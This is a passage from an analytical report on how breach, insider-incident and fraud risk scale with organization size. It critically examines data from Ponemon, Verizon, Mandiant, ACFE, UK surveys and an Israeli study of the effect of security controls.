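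This regression agrees with Wheatley and colleagues' 0.6 even though it also holds constant industry, valuation, profitability, the share of intangible assets and membership in the Fortune 500. But the two estimates are not independent, because both studies use the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's records and could share the same bias towards famous companies. Kamiya and colleagues checked the records for 2012 against news reports and found that they included 17 of the 18 attacks the press had covered. This suggests that the records capture most well-publicized attacks, but a comparison with news reports cannot reveal attacks that never became public.

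The study also counts attacks on subsidiaries, 144 of the 307, against the parent company, so part of the size effect may come from owning many businesses. The coefficients come from the 2018 working paper, which became *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (2021).

The study also shows why such controls are necessary. Board risk committees were more common among victims (8.2%) than among other companies (5.4%), but once the regression held size, industry and other traits constant, companies with a committee were less likely to be victims.

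The effect of size is much weaker among ordinary firms. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj, 2025) analyzed 8,377 Canadian firms using two official surveys for 2021. With more than 50 other traits held constant, large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely to report an incident than small ones (10 to 49 employees); the overall rate was 18%. Medium-sized firms were no different from small ones.

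Even the result for large firms is fragile. Jasiak and colleagues used a lasso regression, which drops weak predictors, and then corrected the estimates for the bias this causes. The lasso dropped firm size entirely, and the 5.7-point difference appeared only after the correction, with a p-value of 0.03. Among more than 50 predictors, two or three would reach that level by chance. The lasso kept a stronger predictor, which was whether a firm stored confidential data in the cloud. Firms that did were 6.7 points more likely to report an incident. Both results are associations, and those firms may simply have better logs.

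### Hospitals

Hospitals are a useful test because they do similar work and hold similar data, and US law requires them to report breaches. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* (Dolezel, Beauvais and colleagues, 2023) examined whether any hospital in each of 1,032 US counties had reported a breach in 2022. Inpatient workload, which combines the number of beds, how full they are and how sick the patients are, had the highest odds ratio of any predictor. The presence of a medical center and the presence of a pediatric trauma center had the next highest.

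Using counties as the unit of analysis is a problem, however, because a county with six hospitals has six chances of a breach, and counties with large hospitals tend to have more hospitals. A high odds ratio for workload could partly reflect the number of hospitals rather than their size.

Earlier hospital studies found conflicting effects of size. Dolezel and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis of more than 6,000 health care facilities, which found that breaches were more likely at those with more staffed beds, outpatient visits and operations. They also cite Angst and colleagues, who found a higher risk at hospitals that were smaller, older, for-profit or nonacademic. The studies use different periods and control variables, so either the effect of size varies or it is too weak to appear consistently across methods.

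*Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* compares 205 yearly observations of breached hospitals with 2,405 of hospitals that were never breached. The breached hospitals had 1.5 times as many beds on average (349 compared with 225), but they were nine times as likely to be teaching hospitals (61% compared with 7%). They also spent three times as much on IT capital, or nearly twice as much per bed. The comparison has no controls, but it suggests that the number of beds may matter less than other things larger hospitals tend to have, such as students who rotate through the wards, research databases and more computer systems.

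### Size itself, or what comes with it

Size probably affects breach risk mainly through how visible a company is, how much valuable data it stores and how complex its systems are, rather than through revenue itself. A company that doubled its revenue by doubling its prices would have no more computers, employees or customer records for attackers to exploit. It might become a more attractive target for extortion, but there is little reason to expect its breaches to rise as much as those of a company that doubled its operations.

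There is some evidence for each. In Kamiya and colleagues' first regression, Fortune 500 companies are about 2.5 times as likely to be attacked as other companies with the same assets, using the same conversion as before. That looks like an effect of visibility, although the Fortune 500 ranks companies by revenue, so membership is partly another measure of size. The Canadian result for cloud storage suggests that stored data matters, and the result for teaching hospitals suggests that complexity does.

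Size still has a clear effect in Kamiya and colleagues' regressions after these controls, but this does not prove that size itself matters, because the coefficient on size may pick up whatever the controls miss. The controls are crude. Fortune 500 membership does not distinguish a household name from an obscure wholesaler, and the share of intangible assets is a poor guide to how many customer records a company has.

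Controls can also remove part of the effect of growth, as holding data constant does if companies store more data because they grow. The Canadian regression holds constant cloud storage, remote work and the number of security staff, all of which tend to change as a firm expands. Its 5.7 points therefore estimate only the size effect that remains after those controls. A firm that wants to know how growth will change its risk should start from a comparison with fewer controls.

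The distinction hardly matters for a typical company, because visibility, data and complexity usually all grow with size, but it matters a great deal for an unusual one. A company with 300 employees, worldwide fame and a very valuable secret would look safe in any model based on headcount. Wheatley and colleagues similarly note that applying their results to another organization requires assuming that it is as attractive to attackers and as easy to penetrate as a listed company of the same size.

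### Which exponent matters for whom

An insurer needs the expected loss per dollar of revenue, which depends on both frequency and severity. If the cost of a breach grows as s^c, losses per dollar grow as s^(b + c − 1). Cyentia's figures give a rough estimate in dollars instead of records. Between the $100 million to $1 billion tier and the $10 billion to $100 billion tier, frequency grows with an exponent of about 0.5. The 95th percentile of losses rises from $12 million to about $260 million, an exponent of nearly 0.7, while the median rises with an exponent of perhaps 0.3. So b + c is about 1.2 for extreme losses and 0.8 for typical ones.

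Losses per dollar of revenue therefore change fairly little with size. A company with ten times the revenue should pay about six times the premium if the sum is 0.8, and about 16 times if it is 1.2. Since a few extreme cases account for most of the losses, an insurer is probably safer using the higher figure.

The holder of one indivisible secret, such as a drug formula or model weights, needs the risk per organization, so the relevant exponent is b alone. This risk should not be divided by size, because a company with ten times as many employees still has only one secret to lose. With b = 0.6, tenfold growth means about four times as many breaches, so the share of breaches that reach the secret would have to fall to about a quarter to keep the risk constant. This is an extrapolation, because the estimates of 0.6 come from breaches of personal data, and attackers who want a design or a formula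 may choose their targets differently.

When there is a secret to protect, the comparison of one large firm with ten small ones also depends on how many of the small firms hold it. If only one does, the secret is exposed to a quarter as many breaches as it would be at the large firm. If all ten hold a copy, it is exposed to 2.5 times as many, because a thief needs to succeed at only one of them.

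## Insider incidents by size of workforce

Researchers often count insider incidents separately because insiders don't have to break in. Every hire adds one more person who could steal a file or send it to the wrong address. If all employees were equally likely to do this, insider incidents would grow in proportion to headcount, which means a scaling exponent of 1. The exponent for publicly known breaches at listed companies is about 0.6.

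If there were one insider incident a year for every 1,000 employees, a firm with 100 employees would average one every ten years, and a firm with 10,000 would average ten a year.

The real exponent could be lower or higher. A large company can limit each employee to a small part of its data and divide a payment process among three people so that nobody can steal alone, while a firm with eight employees may have one bookkeeper who does everything. But people at a large company also know fewer of their colleagues, and some keep access from previous roles because nobody remembers to remove it.

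### Costs by headcount in the Ponemon study

The most widely quoted figures come from the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats, sponsored the report. The institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organizations, which together had 7,490 insider incidents.

| Cause | Share of incidents | Average number per organization | Average cost per incident | Average yearly cost |
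|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 53% | 13.8 | $747,107 | $10.3 million |
| Malice | 27% | 6.3 | $742,125 | $4.7 million |
| Stolen credentials | 20% | 5.3 | $842,462 | $4.5 million |

The last row covers outsiders who log in as employees, so a fifth of these "insider" incidents are external attacks. Among the rest, there are about two careless incidents for every malicious one.

The averages add up to 25.4 incidents per organization, which doesn't match the 21.2 implied by 7,490 incidents at 354 organizations. The headline cost of $19.5 million a year depends on the higher figure and would be about $16 million with the lower one.

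Organizations with fewer than 500 employees spent an average of $8.9 million on insider incidents over the year, and those with more than 75,000 spent $28.4 million. Cost therefore rose 3.2-fold while headcount rose at least 150-fold (75,000 ÷ 500):

exponent ≤ log(3.2) ÷ log(150) ≈ 0.23

This exponent is a maximum because both size groups are open-ended. If typical firms in the two groups had 250 and 150,000 employees, headcount would differ 600-fold and the exponent would be 0.18.

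Two earlier editions from the Ponemon Institute, *Cost of Insider Threats* (2020) and *2022 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022), give similar results.

| Edition | Fewer than 500 employees | More than 75,000 employees | Ratio | Highest possible exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.68 million | $17.92 million | 2.3 | 0.17 |
| 2022 | $8.13 million | $22.68 million | 2.8 | 0.20 |
| 2026 | $8.9 million | $28.4 million | 3.2 | 0.23 |

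The 2020 edition is inconsistent about its top figure, which it also gives for companies with 25,001 to 75,000 employees. But in every edition, the cost per employee is far lower at the largest organizations. In 2026 it was more than $17,800 at the smallest and less than $380 at the largest, at least a 47-fold difference.

### Why the low exponent is misleading

The comparison has a serious selection bias because the study included only organizations with at least one material insider incident. That condition could exclude most small firms in an ordinary year but hardly any giant ones, so the 47-fold difference probably overstates how much riskier an employee of a small firm is than an employee of a giant company.

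At the rate assumed earlier, one incident per 1,000 employees, about 10% of firms with 100 employees would have an incident in a given year (if incidents occur independently). The firms that had one would average 1.05 incidents each, and firms with 10,000 employees would average 10. A study that included only firms with incidents would therefore find a 9.5-fold difference in incidents per firm, when the true difference is 100-fold, and would estimate an exponent of 0.49 instead of 1.

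The small firms in the sample also look unusual. Few firms with 400 employees could survive spending $8.9 million a year on insider incidents. The median insurance claim in Verizon's smallest revenue group, by comparison, was about $38,000. The Ponemon Institute interviewed an average of 25 IT and security staff per organization, more than many firms of that size employ in those roles. The sample may not include any firms that small, since the sponsor's press release, DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026), gives the range as 500 to more than 75,000 employees.

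Total cost is also a poor measure of how many incidents occur, because it depends on the cost of each one. If large companies spend less per incident, perhaps because they already employ investigators, the number of incidents will rise faster with size than total cost does. For example, if cost per incident scaled with size with an exponent of −0.3, a total-cost exponent of 0.23 would imply an exponent of 0.53 for the number of incidents.

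The costs are rough estimates. In the 2020 edition, the Ponemon Institute extrapolated internal costs from staff time and added a share of overheads such as multi-year technology investments. Technology made up 30% of costs in the 2026 study. A company that buys monitoring software therefore appears to have more expensive insider incidents, even if it would have bought the software anyway.

### Incident counts by headcount

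The 2020 edition directly compared headcount with the number of incidents at 204 organizations. Larger organizations had more incidents, but headcount explained only 21% of the variation in a simple linear regression. The slope can't be converted into a scaling exponent because the chart orders companies by headcount instead of plotting them on a numerical headcount scale.

The range of the counts still limits how steeply incidents could have risen with headcount. Every company reported between 1 and 45 incidents. Even if every firm with fewer than 500 employees had 1 and every firm with more than 75,000 had 45, the exponent would be at most 0.76 (log 45 ÷ log 150). Within this sample, recorded incidents therefore did not grow in proportion to headcount.

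This may result from how companies count incidents. Among 75,000 people, far more than 45 probably send a confidential file to the wrong person in a year. A large company's security team may record only the cases it has time to investigate. The selection bias described above would also lower the exponent. These counts can't rule out an exponent of 1 for actual incidents.

### The claim of seven avoided incidents

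According to DTEX, 63% of the organizations have a dedicated insider-risk program. DTEX also reports that these programs each prevented an average of seven incidents and saved $8.2 million in 2025. The return on such programs is described as proven on the download page for the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026).

The press release doesn't explain where the number of prevented incidents comes from. The organizations may have estimated it themselves, which would make it partly the opinion of people who chose or run the programs. Or the institute may have compared organizations with and without a program. That comparison would need to account for size, because large companies probably both have more incidents and are more likely to have a program. It would also need to account for programs detecting incidents that organizations without one miss.

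The savings are also hard to explain, because they come to about $1.17 million per avoided incident, while the most expensive type of incident in the study costs $842,462 on average.

DTEX favors monitoring and education over blocking as a response to unauthorized AI tools. In Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, its chief technology officer, Raj Koo, credited this approach with preventing the seven incidents and cutting the average containment time from 81 to 67 days. But 81 and 67 days are the averages for all organizations in two successive years, whatever approach they took. The article says only that programs "correspond with" fewer incidents.

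The trend over time doesn't support the claim. Spending on insider risk rose from 8.2% of IT security budgets in 2023 to 19% in 2025, but the share of organizations with more than 20 incidents a year also rose, from 57% in the previous study to 68%. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) concluded that organizations were not making progress in reducing the cost or frequency of insider incidents. However, the rise doesn't show that the programs failed, because more monitoring could have uncovered more incidents.

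### Fraud by employees

Fraud investigations have different biases and provide a useful comparison. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Many of these cases, such as padded expense claims, have little to do with information security, but they also involve trusted people abusing their access.

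| Employees | Cases | Median loss | Loss exceeded in a quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 459 | $126,000 | $500,000 |
| 100–999 | 493 | $110,000 | $570,000 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 622 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 535 | $123,000 | $900,000 |

The median loss from fraud hardly changes with workforce size, whereas the median loss in Verizon's insurance claims rose sevenfold from the smallest to the largest revenue group. Fraud losses vary much more with the perpetrator's position, with a median of $50,000 for ordinary employees, $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners or executives. An employee who submits false invoices can probably steal only as much as one person can approve, however many people the organization employs.

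Small organizations had fewer defences against fraud. Of those with fewer than 100 employees, 24% had a hotline for reporting suspicions and 16% had a dedicated fraud team, compared with 85% and 65% of larger organizations. Frauds that depend on one person handling money unsupervised were also more common in the small organizations' cases. Check and payment tampering appeared in 18% of their cases and 8% of larger organizations' cases, and skimming (taking money before anyone records it) appeared in 17% and 6%.

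Theft of noncash assets, the category closest to stealing a design, was about equally common in small organizations (19%) and larger ones (21%). It was most common in manufacturing and retail, so much of it probably involved materials and merchandise.

The number of cases in each size group can't be used to calculate a fraud rate, because the data come from fraud examiners, 59% of whom work in-house, and few small firms employ an examiner. ACFE gives a similar warning about its figures by industry.

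The losses are also biased, because each examiner described only the largest case they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The largest of 20 cases would typically be at about the 97th percentile of losses, while an examiner's only case would be an ordinary one. If examiners at large companies have more cases, as seems likely, the table overstates typical losses there. But small firms may call in an examiner only when a lot of money is missing, which would inflate their losses too. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the flat median is weak evidence that insider fraud costs the same at companies of every size.

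### Insiders in breach collections

Insiders have a much smaller role in general breach data. Verizon's 2026 report includes 766 breaches involving "privilege misuse," in which people deliberately misuse their legitimate access. These made up 3.4% of the total, down from a peak of nearly 8% in the 2024 edition. Verizon attributes some of the decline to changes in which organizations contribute data and how well they can detect malicious insiders. Another 1,750 breaches resulted from mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong recipient.

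The motive in 60% of the deliberate misuse breaches was convenience, as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. The Ponemon Institute would probably count these cases as negligence, because its study includes ignoring security policies in that category. If the 60% applies to all 766 misuse breaches, reclassifying the convenience cases as careless would leave about 306 malicious breaches and 2,210 careless ones. Malice would then account for 12% of insider breaches, compared with 34% in the Ponemon study after excluding stolen credentials.

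Verizon's data cannot show how misuse varies with organization size, because its SMB cases are unrepresentative and include no insiders. One of the report's contributors, which monitors almost 270,000 work computers, found that about 1 in 500 employees had used a work device to access extremist, violent or exploitative material. An outsider who found out could blackmail them into helping with an attack.

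If this rate is the same everywhere, a firm with 100 employees has an 18% chance of employing at least one person open to this kind of blackmail, while a firm with 5,000 should expect to employ about ten. But if only 50 of the 5,000 can access a particular secret, the chance that at least one of those 50 is open to such blackmail is about 10%. The number of people with access is therefore a better guide to the insider risk to one asset than total headcount.

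Careless exposure of data may also grow with the number of users. In the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had unauthorized AI extensions in their browsers, and some of these extensions collect the contents of the pages a user visits. Verizon doesn't report whether that share differs between small and large companies.

Publicly known incidents include few insider cases. The Cyentia Institute divides incidents into nine patterns. Insider misuse never ranked above fourth between 2009 and 2024, and its share has fallen markedly. According to Cyentia, this is because remote attacks are easier to carry out on a large scale, and because encryption and stricter rules on data handling have made hands-on theft harder.

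A falling share does not necessarily mean fewer cases. Total recorded incidents rose more than sixfold over the period, so the number of insider cases would have fallen only if their share had dropped by more than 85%. Many cases also never become public. In ACFE's data, organizations referred only 54% of frauds to law enforcement. Some did not refer cases because they preferred internal discipline or feared bad publicity. If an employer quietly fires someone for copying files, the case may not appear in a database of lawsuits and breach notices.

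### North Korean IT workers

Some insiders get their access by fraud. Verizon's 2026 report describes a scheme in which North Korean IT workers use stolen identities to apply for remote jobs. Accomplices keep the work computers in "laptop farms" in the country where the employer expects the worker to be, and the North Koreans operate them remotely so that they appear to be working locally. Some did the job so well that their employers considered them among their best recent hires.

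The workers' main purpose seems to be earning salaries. Industry sources have suggested that some of them also help state-sponsored hackers get in, but Verizon did not have enough data to confirm this.

Verizon estimates that the workers used about 15,000 stolen identities and that each typically used three to five at a time. That implies 3,000 to 5,000 workers, which Verizon describes as "low thousands" with considerable uncertainty. The number of employers affected is harder to estimate because one worker can hold several jobs, some identities may never have led to a job, and companies don't have to disclose that they hired an impostor.

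The known targets include companies in many industries. Software jobs were the most common, particularly in front-end, full-stack and blockchain development, and the workers have recently started applying for positions in human resources and marketing. Other researchers cited by Verizon have seen them move towards AI jobs, apparently because those are well paid and often remote.

Verizon gives no breakdown by employer size, so it is unclear whether large or small companies hire more of these workers per employee. The number of remote hires is probably a better measure of exposure than headcount. A software company that grows from 100 to 300 employees in a year by recruiting remotely has 200 opportunities to hire an impostor, while a factory with 5,000 employees that recruits 50 local people in person has almost none.

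## Whether larger security teams and better detection reduce breaches

Every new employee could steal or lose data, but a growing company can also hire more security staff. Large organizations have far more security measures than small ones, but it is harder to tell how many breaches those measures prevent.

### Controls, staff and budgets by size

Almost every control (a specific protective measure) in the UK survey was more common in larger businesses. These are some of DSIT's figures for 2025/2026:

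| Control | All businesses | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training in the past year | 19% | 54% | 84% |
| Formal incident-response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| List of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Risk assessment covering cyber security | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Any two-factor authentication | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Monitoring tools, or any monitoring of users | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Backups | 88% | 95% | 90% |
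| External security provider | 48% | 70% | 42% |

The gap between small and large firms is widest for controls that take up staff time, such as training and planning. Backups are about equally common at all sizes, probably because a small firm can get them through a cheap cloud subscription. The person looking after cyber security had an IT job in only 3% of micro businesses, compared with about 40% of large ones.

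Large businesses were also more likely to look for security risks. Over the previous year, 91% of them carried out at least one of six activities to do so, such as a risk assessment or a penetration test (a simulated attack), compared with 52% of all businesses.

These answers show whether a control exists, but not how much of the organization it covers. A business that requires two-factor authentication for a single application counts the same as one that requires it everywhere. The monitoring row includes any check on user activity, so it doesn't mean that 91% of large businesses have somebody watching the network at night. 30% of large businesses had no list of their critical assets, which makes it hard to know what to protect first.

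The *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, draws on a survey of 587 chief information security officers. At their companies, security spending averaged 0.69% of revenue and 10.9% of IT spending. Staff accounted for 39% of the security budget, software for 29% and outsourcing for 12%. Companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spent 14% of their security software budget on controlling who can log in to which systems, compared with 8% at companies with less than $400 million.

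Small teams are the most stretched. Of the CISOs with fewer than 10 security staff, 72% called their team somewhat or significantly understaffed, compared with 19% of those with 100 or more. But even among the largest teams, only 22% had enough people, and most of the rest described themselves as "stretched thin". Small firms also find it harder to recruit. In ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, a survey of 1,350 organizations by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 59% of small and medium-sized enterprises struggled to fill security jobs, compared with 32% of all organizations. (The EU's usual cut-off for such enterprises is 250 employees.)

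Budget shares are only rough guides. A benchmark of large organizations from RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group for retail and hospitality, puts security spending at 0.75% of revenue, close to the 0.69% above. But according to Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets*, the same benchmark puts IT spending at 3.9% of revenue and security at 5.8% of the IT budget. Multiplying those figures gives only 0.23% of revenue. Perhaps different companies answered each question, or a few with unusual budgets pulled up one of the averages.

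### Why a monitoring team is cheaper for a large company

The cost of round-the-clock monitoring hardly depends on an organization's size. A week has 168 hours, and an analyst is on duty for perhaps 34 of them after allowing for holidays, illness and training. Keeping one seat filled at all times therefore takes about five people. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, the seat costs $750,000 a year.

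| Annual revenue | Security budget at 0.69% of revenue | One seat as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $69,000 | 1,090% |
| $100 million | $690,000 | 109% |
| $1 billion | $6.9 million | 11% |
| $10 billion | $69 million | 1.1% |

A company with less than about $109 million in revenue could not pay for the seat even with its whole security budget. The real cut-off may be somewhat lower, since smaller companies may spend a larger share of revenue on security, and the 0.69% figure comes only from companies that employ a CISO.

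A larger company also has more to monitor, so the cost rises somewhat with size. If the $10 billion company needed ten seats, it would spend $7.5 million, or 11% of its budget, which is still a tenth of the burden on the $100 million company. Monitoring gets relatively cheaper with size as long as the number of seats grows more slowly than revenue.

Small companies can share the cost through an outside provider. If the provider spreads one seat over 50 customers, each pays $15,000 plus the provider's profit, which even the $10 million company could afford. In DSIT's interviews, organizations with small teams called 24-hour cover a significant advantage of using an outside provider. This may also be why outsourcing peaks among medium businesses, since the largest can afford their own staff. External providers serve 44% of micro, 64% of small, 70% of medium and 42% of large businesses. However,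 an analyst who watches 50 networks will probably know each of them less well than an employee would.

### Self-rated resilience and modeled preparedness

Executives at large organizations also rate their cyber resilience more favorably. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organizations said their resilience met their minimum requirements, 19% said it exceeded them, and 17% called it insufficient. Smaller organizations were twice as likely as large ones to report insufficient resilience, according to the accompanying press release, *New Report*.

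Of the organizations that rated their resilience highly, 78% said they had the skills they needed, compared with 15% of those that rated it insufficient. They were also more likely to simulate incidents or plan recovery exercises with partners (44% compared with 16%). But the same people rated their organization's resilience and described its practices. An executive who knows that the team lacks skills is unlikely to call the organization highly resilient, regardless of how many breaches it has had. The standard also varies because each organization rates itself against its own requirements.

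*Cyberattacks and Firm Size*, published by the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research in September 2025, shows a different pattern. It plots scores for thousands of companies from the ratings firm CyberCube against their revenue. Exposure to attacks rose with revenue in all eight sectors and was especially high in finance. Security preparedness, scored separately, was fairly high for very small firms, dipped for those with $1 million to $10 million in revenue, and then rose sharply for the largest.

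The analysis's explanation is that very small firms have little worth stealing and the largest can pay for dedicated security teams, while firms in between attract attackers but often can't afford strong defences. The analysis calls these firms "mid-size", but most people would call a business with $5 million in revenue small, so the dip doesn't mean that companies with several hundred employees are the least prepared.

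The high scores of the smallest firms probably don't reflect good security either. The preparedness score also counts how susceptible a firm is to attack, so a firm that few criminals target can score well with hardly any defences. The UK survey shows no such dip in the controls themselves. For example, 31% of micro businesses had a formal security policy and 14% had trained staff, compared with 52% and 33% of small businesses.

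CyberCube's scores come from a model rather than direct observation, as the Office of Financial Research notes. If the model assumes that large companies attract more attacks, scored exposure will rise with revenue whether or not larger companies are actually attacked more. The scores help show how insurers might judge a firm, but they can't confirm that firms in the dip have more breaches.

### How victims learn of an intrusion

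Detection can limit what an intruder reaches after a break-in. The best recent figures are in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Median dwell time, the time an intruder is present before being detected, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

In 52% of the 2025 cases, victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders such as police or security companies told 34% of victims, down from 43%, and the attackers told the other 14%. In ransomware cases, Mandiant found that attackers told 44% of victims.

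It makes sense to exclude victims who learned of the intrusion from a ransom note, because the note is not evidence of how good their monitoring was. Among the remaining victims, the share that found the intrusion internally rose from 50% to 60%, an apparent improvement, but median dwell time also rose. A longer median is compatible with better security, because better detection can uncover old intrusions that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and each of these adds a long dwell time to the record.

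Mandiant doesn't split these headline figures by the size of the victim, and none of the datasets discussed so far provides that breakdown. Its cases also aren't a random sample, since small firms are less likely to hire a specialist investigator. Companies with monitoring teams plausibly find intruders sooner, but we can't tell from these figures how much sooner.

A simple model shows when faster detection would help. Suppose an intruder needs T days to reach a valuable asset, and the defender has the same chance of finding the intruder on every day. If the median time to detection is m days, then:

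share of intrusions that reach the asset = 2^(−T ÷ m)

If intruders need 14 days to succeed (T) and the median time to detection (m) is also 14 days, half of them succeed. Halving m to 7 days cuts their success rate to 25%. If m is 122 days, the median for Mandiant's espionage cases, 92% succeed. But if intruders need just one day, halving m from 14 to 7 days lowers their success rate only from 95% to 91%. Fast detection is most useful when something else slows the intruder down, such as a separate network for the most valuable files.

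### Why firms with more controls report more incidents

In raw data, firms with more security controls often report more incidents than firms with fewer, for three main reasons. More heavily targeted firms buy more security, firms that have had a breach buy more afterwards, and firms with good monitoring detect more of their incidents.

The first reason alone can reverse the result. In an invented example, strong controls halve the risk for every firm, but frequently targeted firms are more likely to have them.

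| | Strong controls | Weak controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely targeted firms | 200 firms, 5% have an incident | 800 firms, 10% have an incident |
| Frequently targeted firms | 800 firms, 30% have an incident | 200 firms, 60% have an incident |
| All firms | 25% have an incident | 20% have an incident |

Woods and Böhme's warning about spurious results applies to the last row, which could be misread on its own as evidence that controls cause incidents. The warning applies even to installing updates, which simple statistics link to more compromises. In studies that account for threat and exposure, security explains an important part of the differences between organizations, especially when the studies combine several indicators of security, probably because any single indicator is a poor measure of the whole.

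Research on US hospitals shows that the timing of security investment matters. Angst and colleagues found that hospitals investing more in security were more likely to have a breach. Kwon and Johnson separated investments made before a breach from those made after one, and found that hospitals that invested beforehand were less likely to have a later breach. That comparison removes the effect of buying security in response to a breach, but hospitals that invest early may also be better managed in other ways that reduce breaches.

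### The effect of controls in Israel

The most ambitious attempt to separate cause from effect is *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues. It uses a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses with more than 10 employees, which 81% of the selected firms answered. The survey covered 20 controls and whether the firm had to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. The analysis is limited to the 993 firms that knew of a government security directive from 2017. These firms had an average of 15 of the 20 controls, and 46% had handled an attack.

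In an ordinary regression that held size, industry and internet use constant, each additional control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. This misleading result is common.

Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the number of controls but has no other connection with incidents. They chose whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 directive. Their reasoning was that firms that did so were more vigilant and had probably adopted controls before the period covered by the survey. The method amounts to a division:

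1. Firms that had fully implemented the directive had 1.24 more controls than similar firms that had not.
2. They were also about 5.8 points less likely to have an incident (a figure implied by the published coefficients).
3. If the additional controls caused the whole difference, each one lowered the risk by 5.8 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 4.7 points.

Gandal and colleagues estimated that raising the number of security controls from 13 to 18 would lower the chance of an incident from 81% to 58% for large, high-revenue firms that use cloud services and sell online. For the same kind of firm, they estimated that having all six of the most basic controls, which include strong passwords, two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, would lower the chance from 80% to 42%.

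The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is very uncertain. The p-value is 0.09, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the standard error runs from a 10-point reduction to a 1-point increase per control.

The drop from 80% to 42% is also probably too large to credit to six controls. Firms with all six had 18 controls on average, while the others had 13. The two estimates therefore make nearly the same comparison, yet one is a reduction of 23 points and the other 38. In the larger estimate, the six basic controls are credited with the whole benefit of being a vigilant firm, although such firms also had more of the other 14 controls. An earlier draft, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), reported a drop from 69% to 21% for only four controls at large firms without much internet presence. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on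 which controls and firms are included.

The method also fails if vigilance prevents incidents in some way that the 20 controls don't capture, such as through more careful staff, because the controls then appear more effective than they are. The bias could also run the other way. Some firms may have implemented the directive because they had been attacked, which would make it look less effective, and Gandal and colleagues consider their estimate conservative for this reason.

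The study also defines "incident" broadly enough to include attempts that the security team had to deal with, and only about 10% of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The study therefore can't show whether controls prevent serious compromises.

The same regressions give a rough idea of how far large firms' better security makes up for their greater exposure. With the number of controls held constant, firms with revenue above 400 million shekels (about $115 million at the time) were 23 points more likely to have an incident, and having at least 250 employees added another 9 points. A firm that met both conditions had about 2.5 more controls than a similar smaller firm. If each control lowers risk by 4.7 points, those extra controls would lower the firm's risk by about 12 points.

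extra exposure (+33 points) + extra controls (−12 points) = net effect of size (+21 points)

By this estimate, additional security offset a little over a third of the additional exposure, or only about a fifth if security is measured by all six basic controls. Both fractions are as uncertain as the estimates behind them, but they suggest that large firms can have better security than small ones and still have more incidents.

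### What insurers' data add

Insurers can compare the controls that customers report with the claims they later make. A claim is a better outcome than a handled attack, because it normally means that the customer lost money. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies of security controls, 11 of them from industry. One of these is a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh, which linked questionnaires about controls to claims:

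| Control | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (such as disabling unneeded functions) | 5.58 |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops, servers and other endpoints | 2.23 |
| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

These ratios can't all be separate causal effects. If they were, a firm with all six controls would be about 144 times less likely to make a claim than a firm with none, which is hard to believe. Marsh tested each control on its own, so the ratio for one control also includes the benefit of other controls that firms tend to have alongside it.

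Another study in the review found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication does not restore encrypted files, so the difference is probably because organizations that use it are more mature in general and therefore have better ways to recover.

The evidence on multi-factor authentication also shows that an organization can adopt a control without getting its full protection. Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%, but in Marsh's data it had the smallest effect of the 11 controls tested. The review suggests that organizations may apply it inconsistently. An attacker may need only one unprotected account, and if 2% of accounts lack the control, a firm with 50 accounts has one and a firm with 5,000 has 100.

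Another possible reason is that Marsh's customers face more capable attackers. In a study of Google accounts, a login check on the user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks, so it failed four times as often when the attacker had chosen a particular victim.

Insurers have also compared specific technologies. At-Bay found a claims frequency of 0.19% among firms running Microsoft Exchange email, 0.14% among those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% among those using Google's. Some of this difference may reflect the customers rather than the software, for instance if smaller firms are more likely to choose Google.

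Size remains a strong predictor in these studies. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue predicted the likelihood of a claim better than anything else in its data. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A company that hosts ten times as many websites would have ten times as many abused ones even if its security were equally good, so this result doesn't show that security is unimportant. But because size explains so much, a study of security controls can reach badly wrong conclusions if it measures size poorly.

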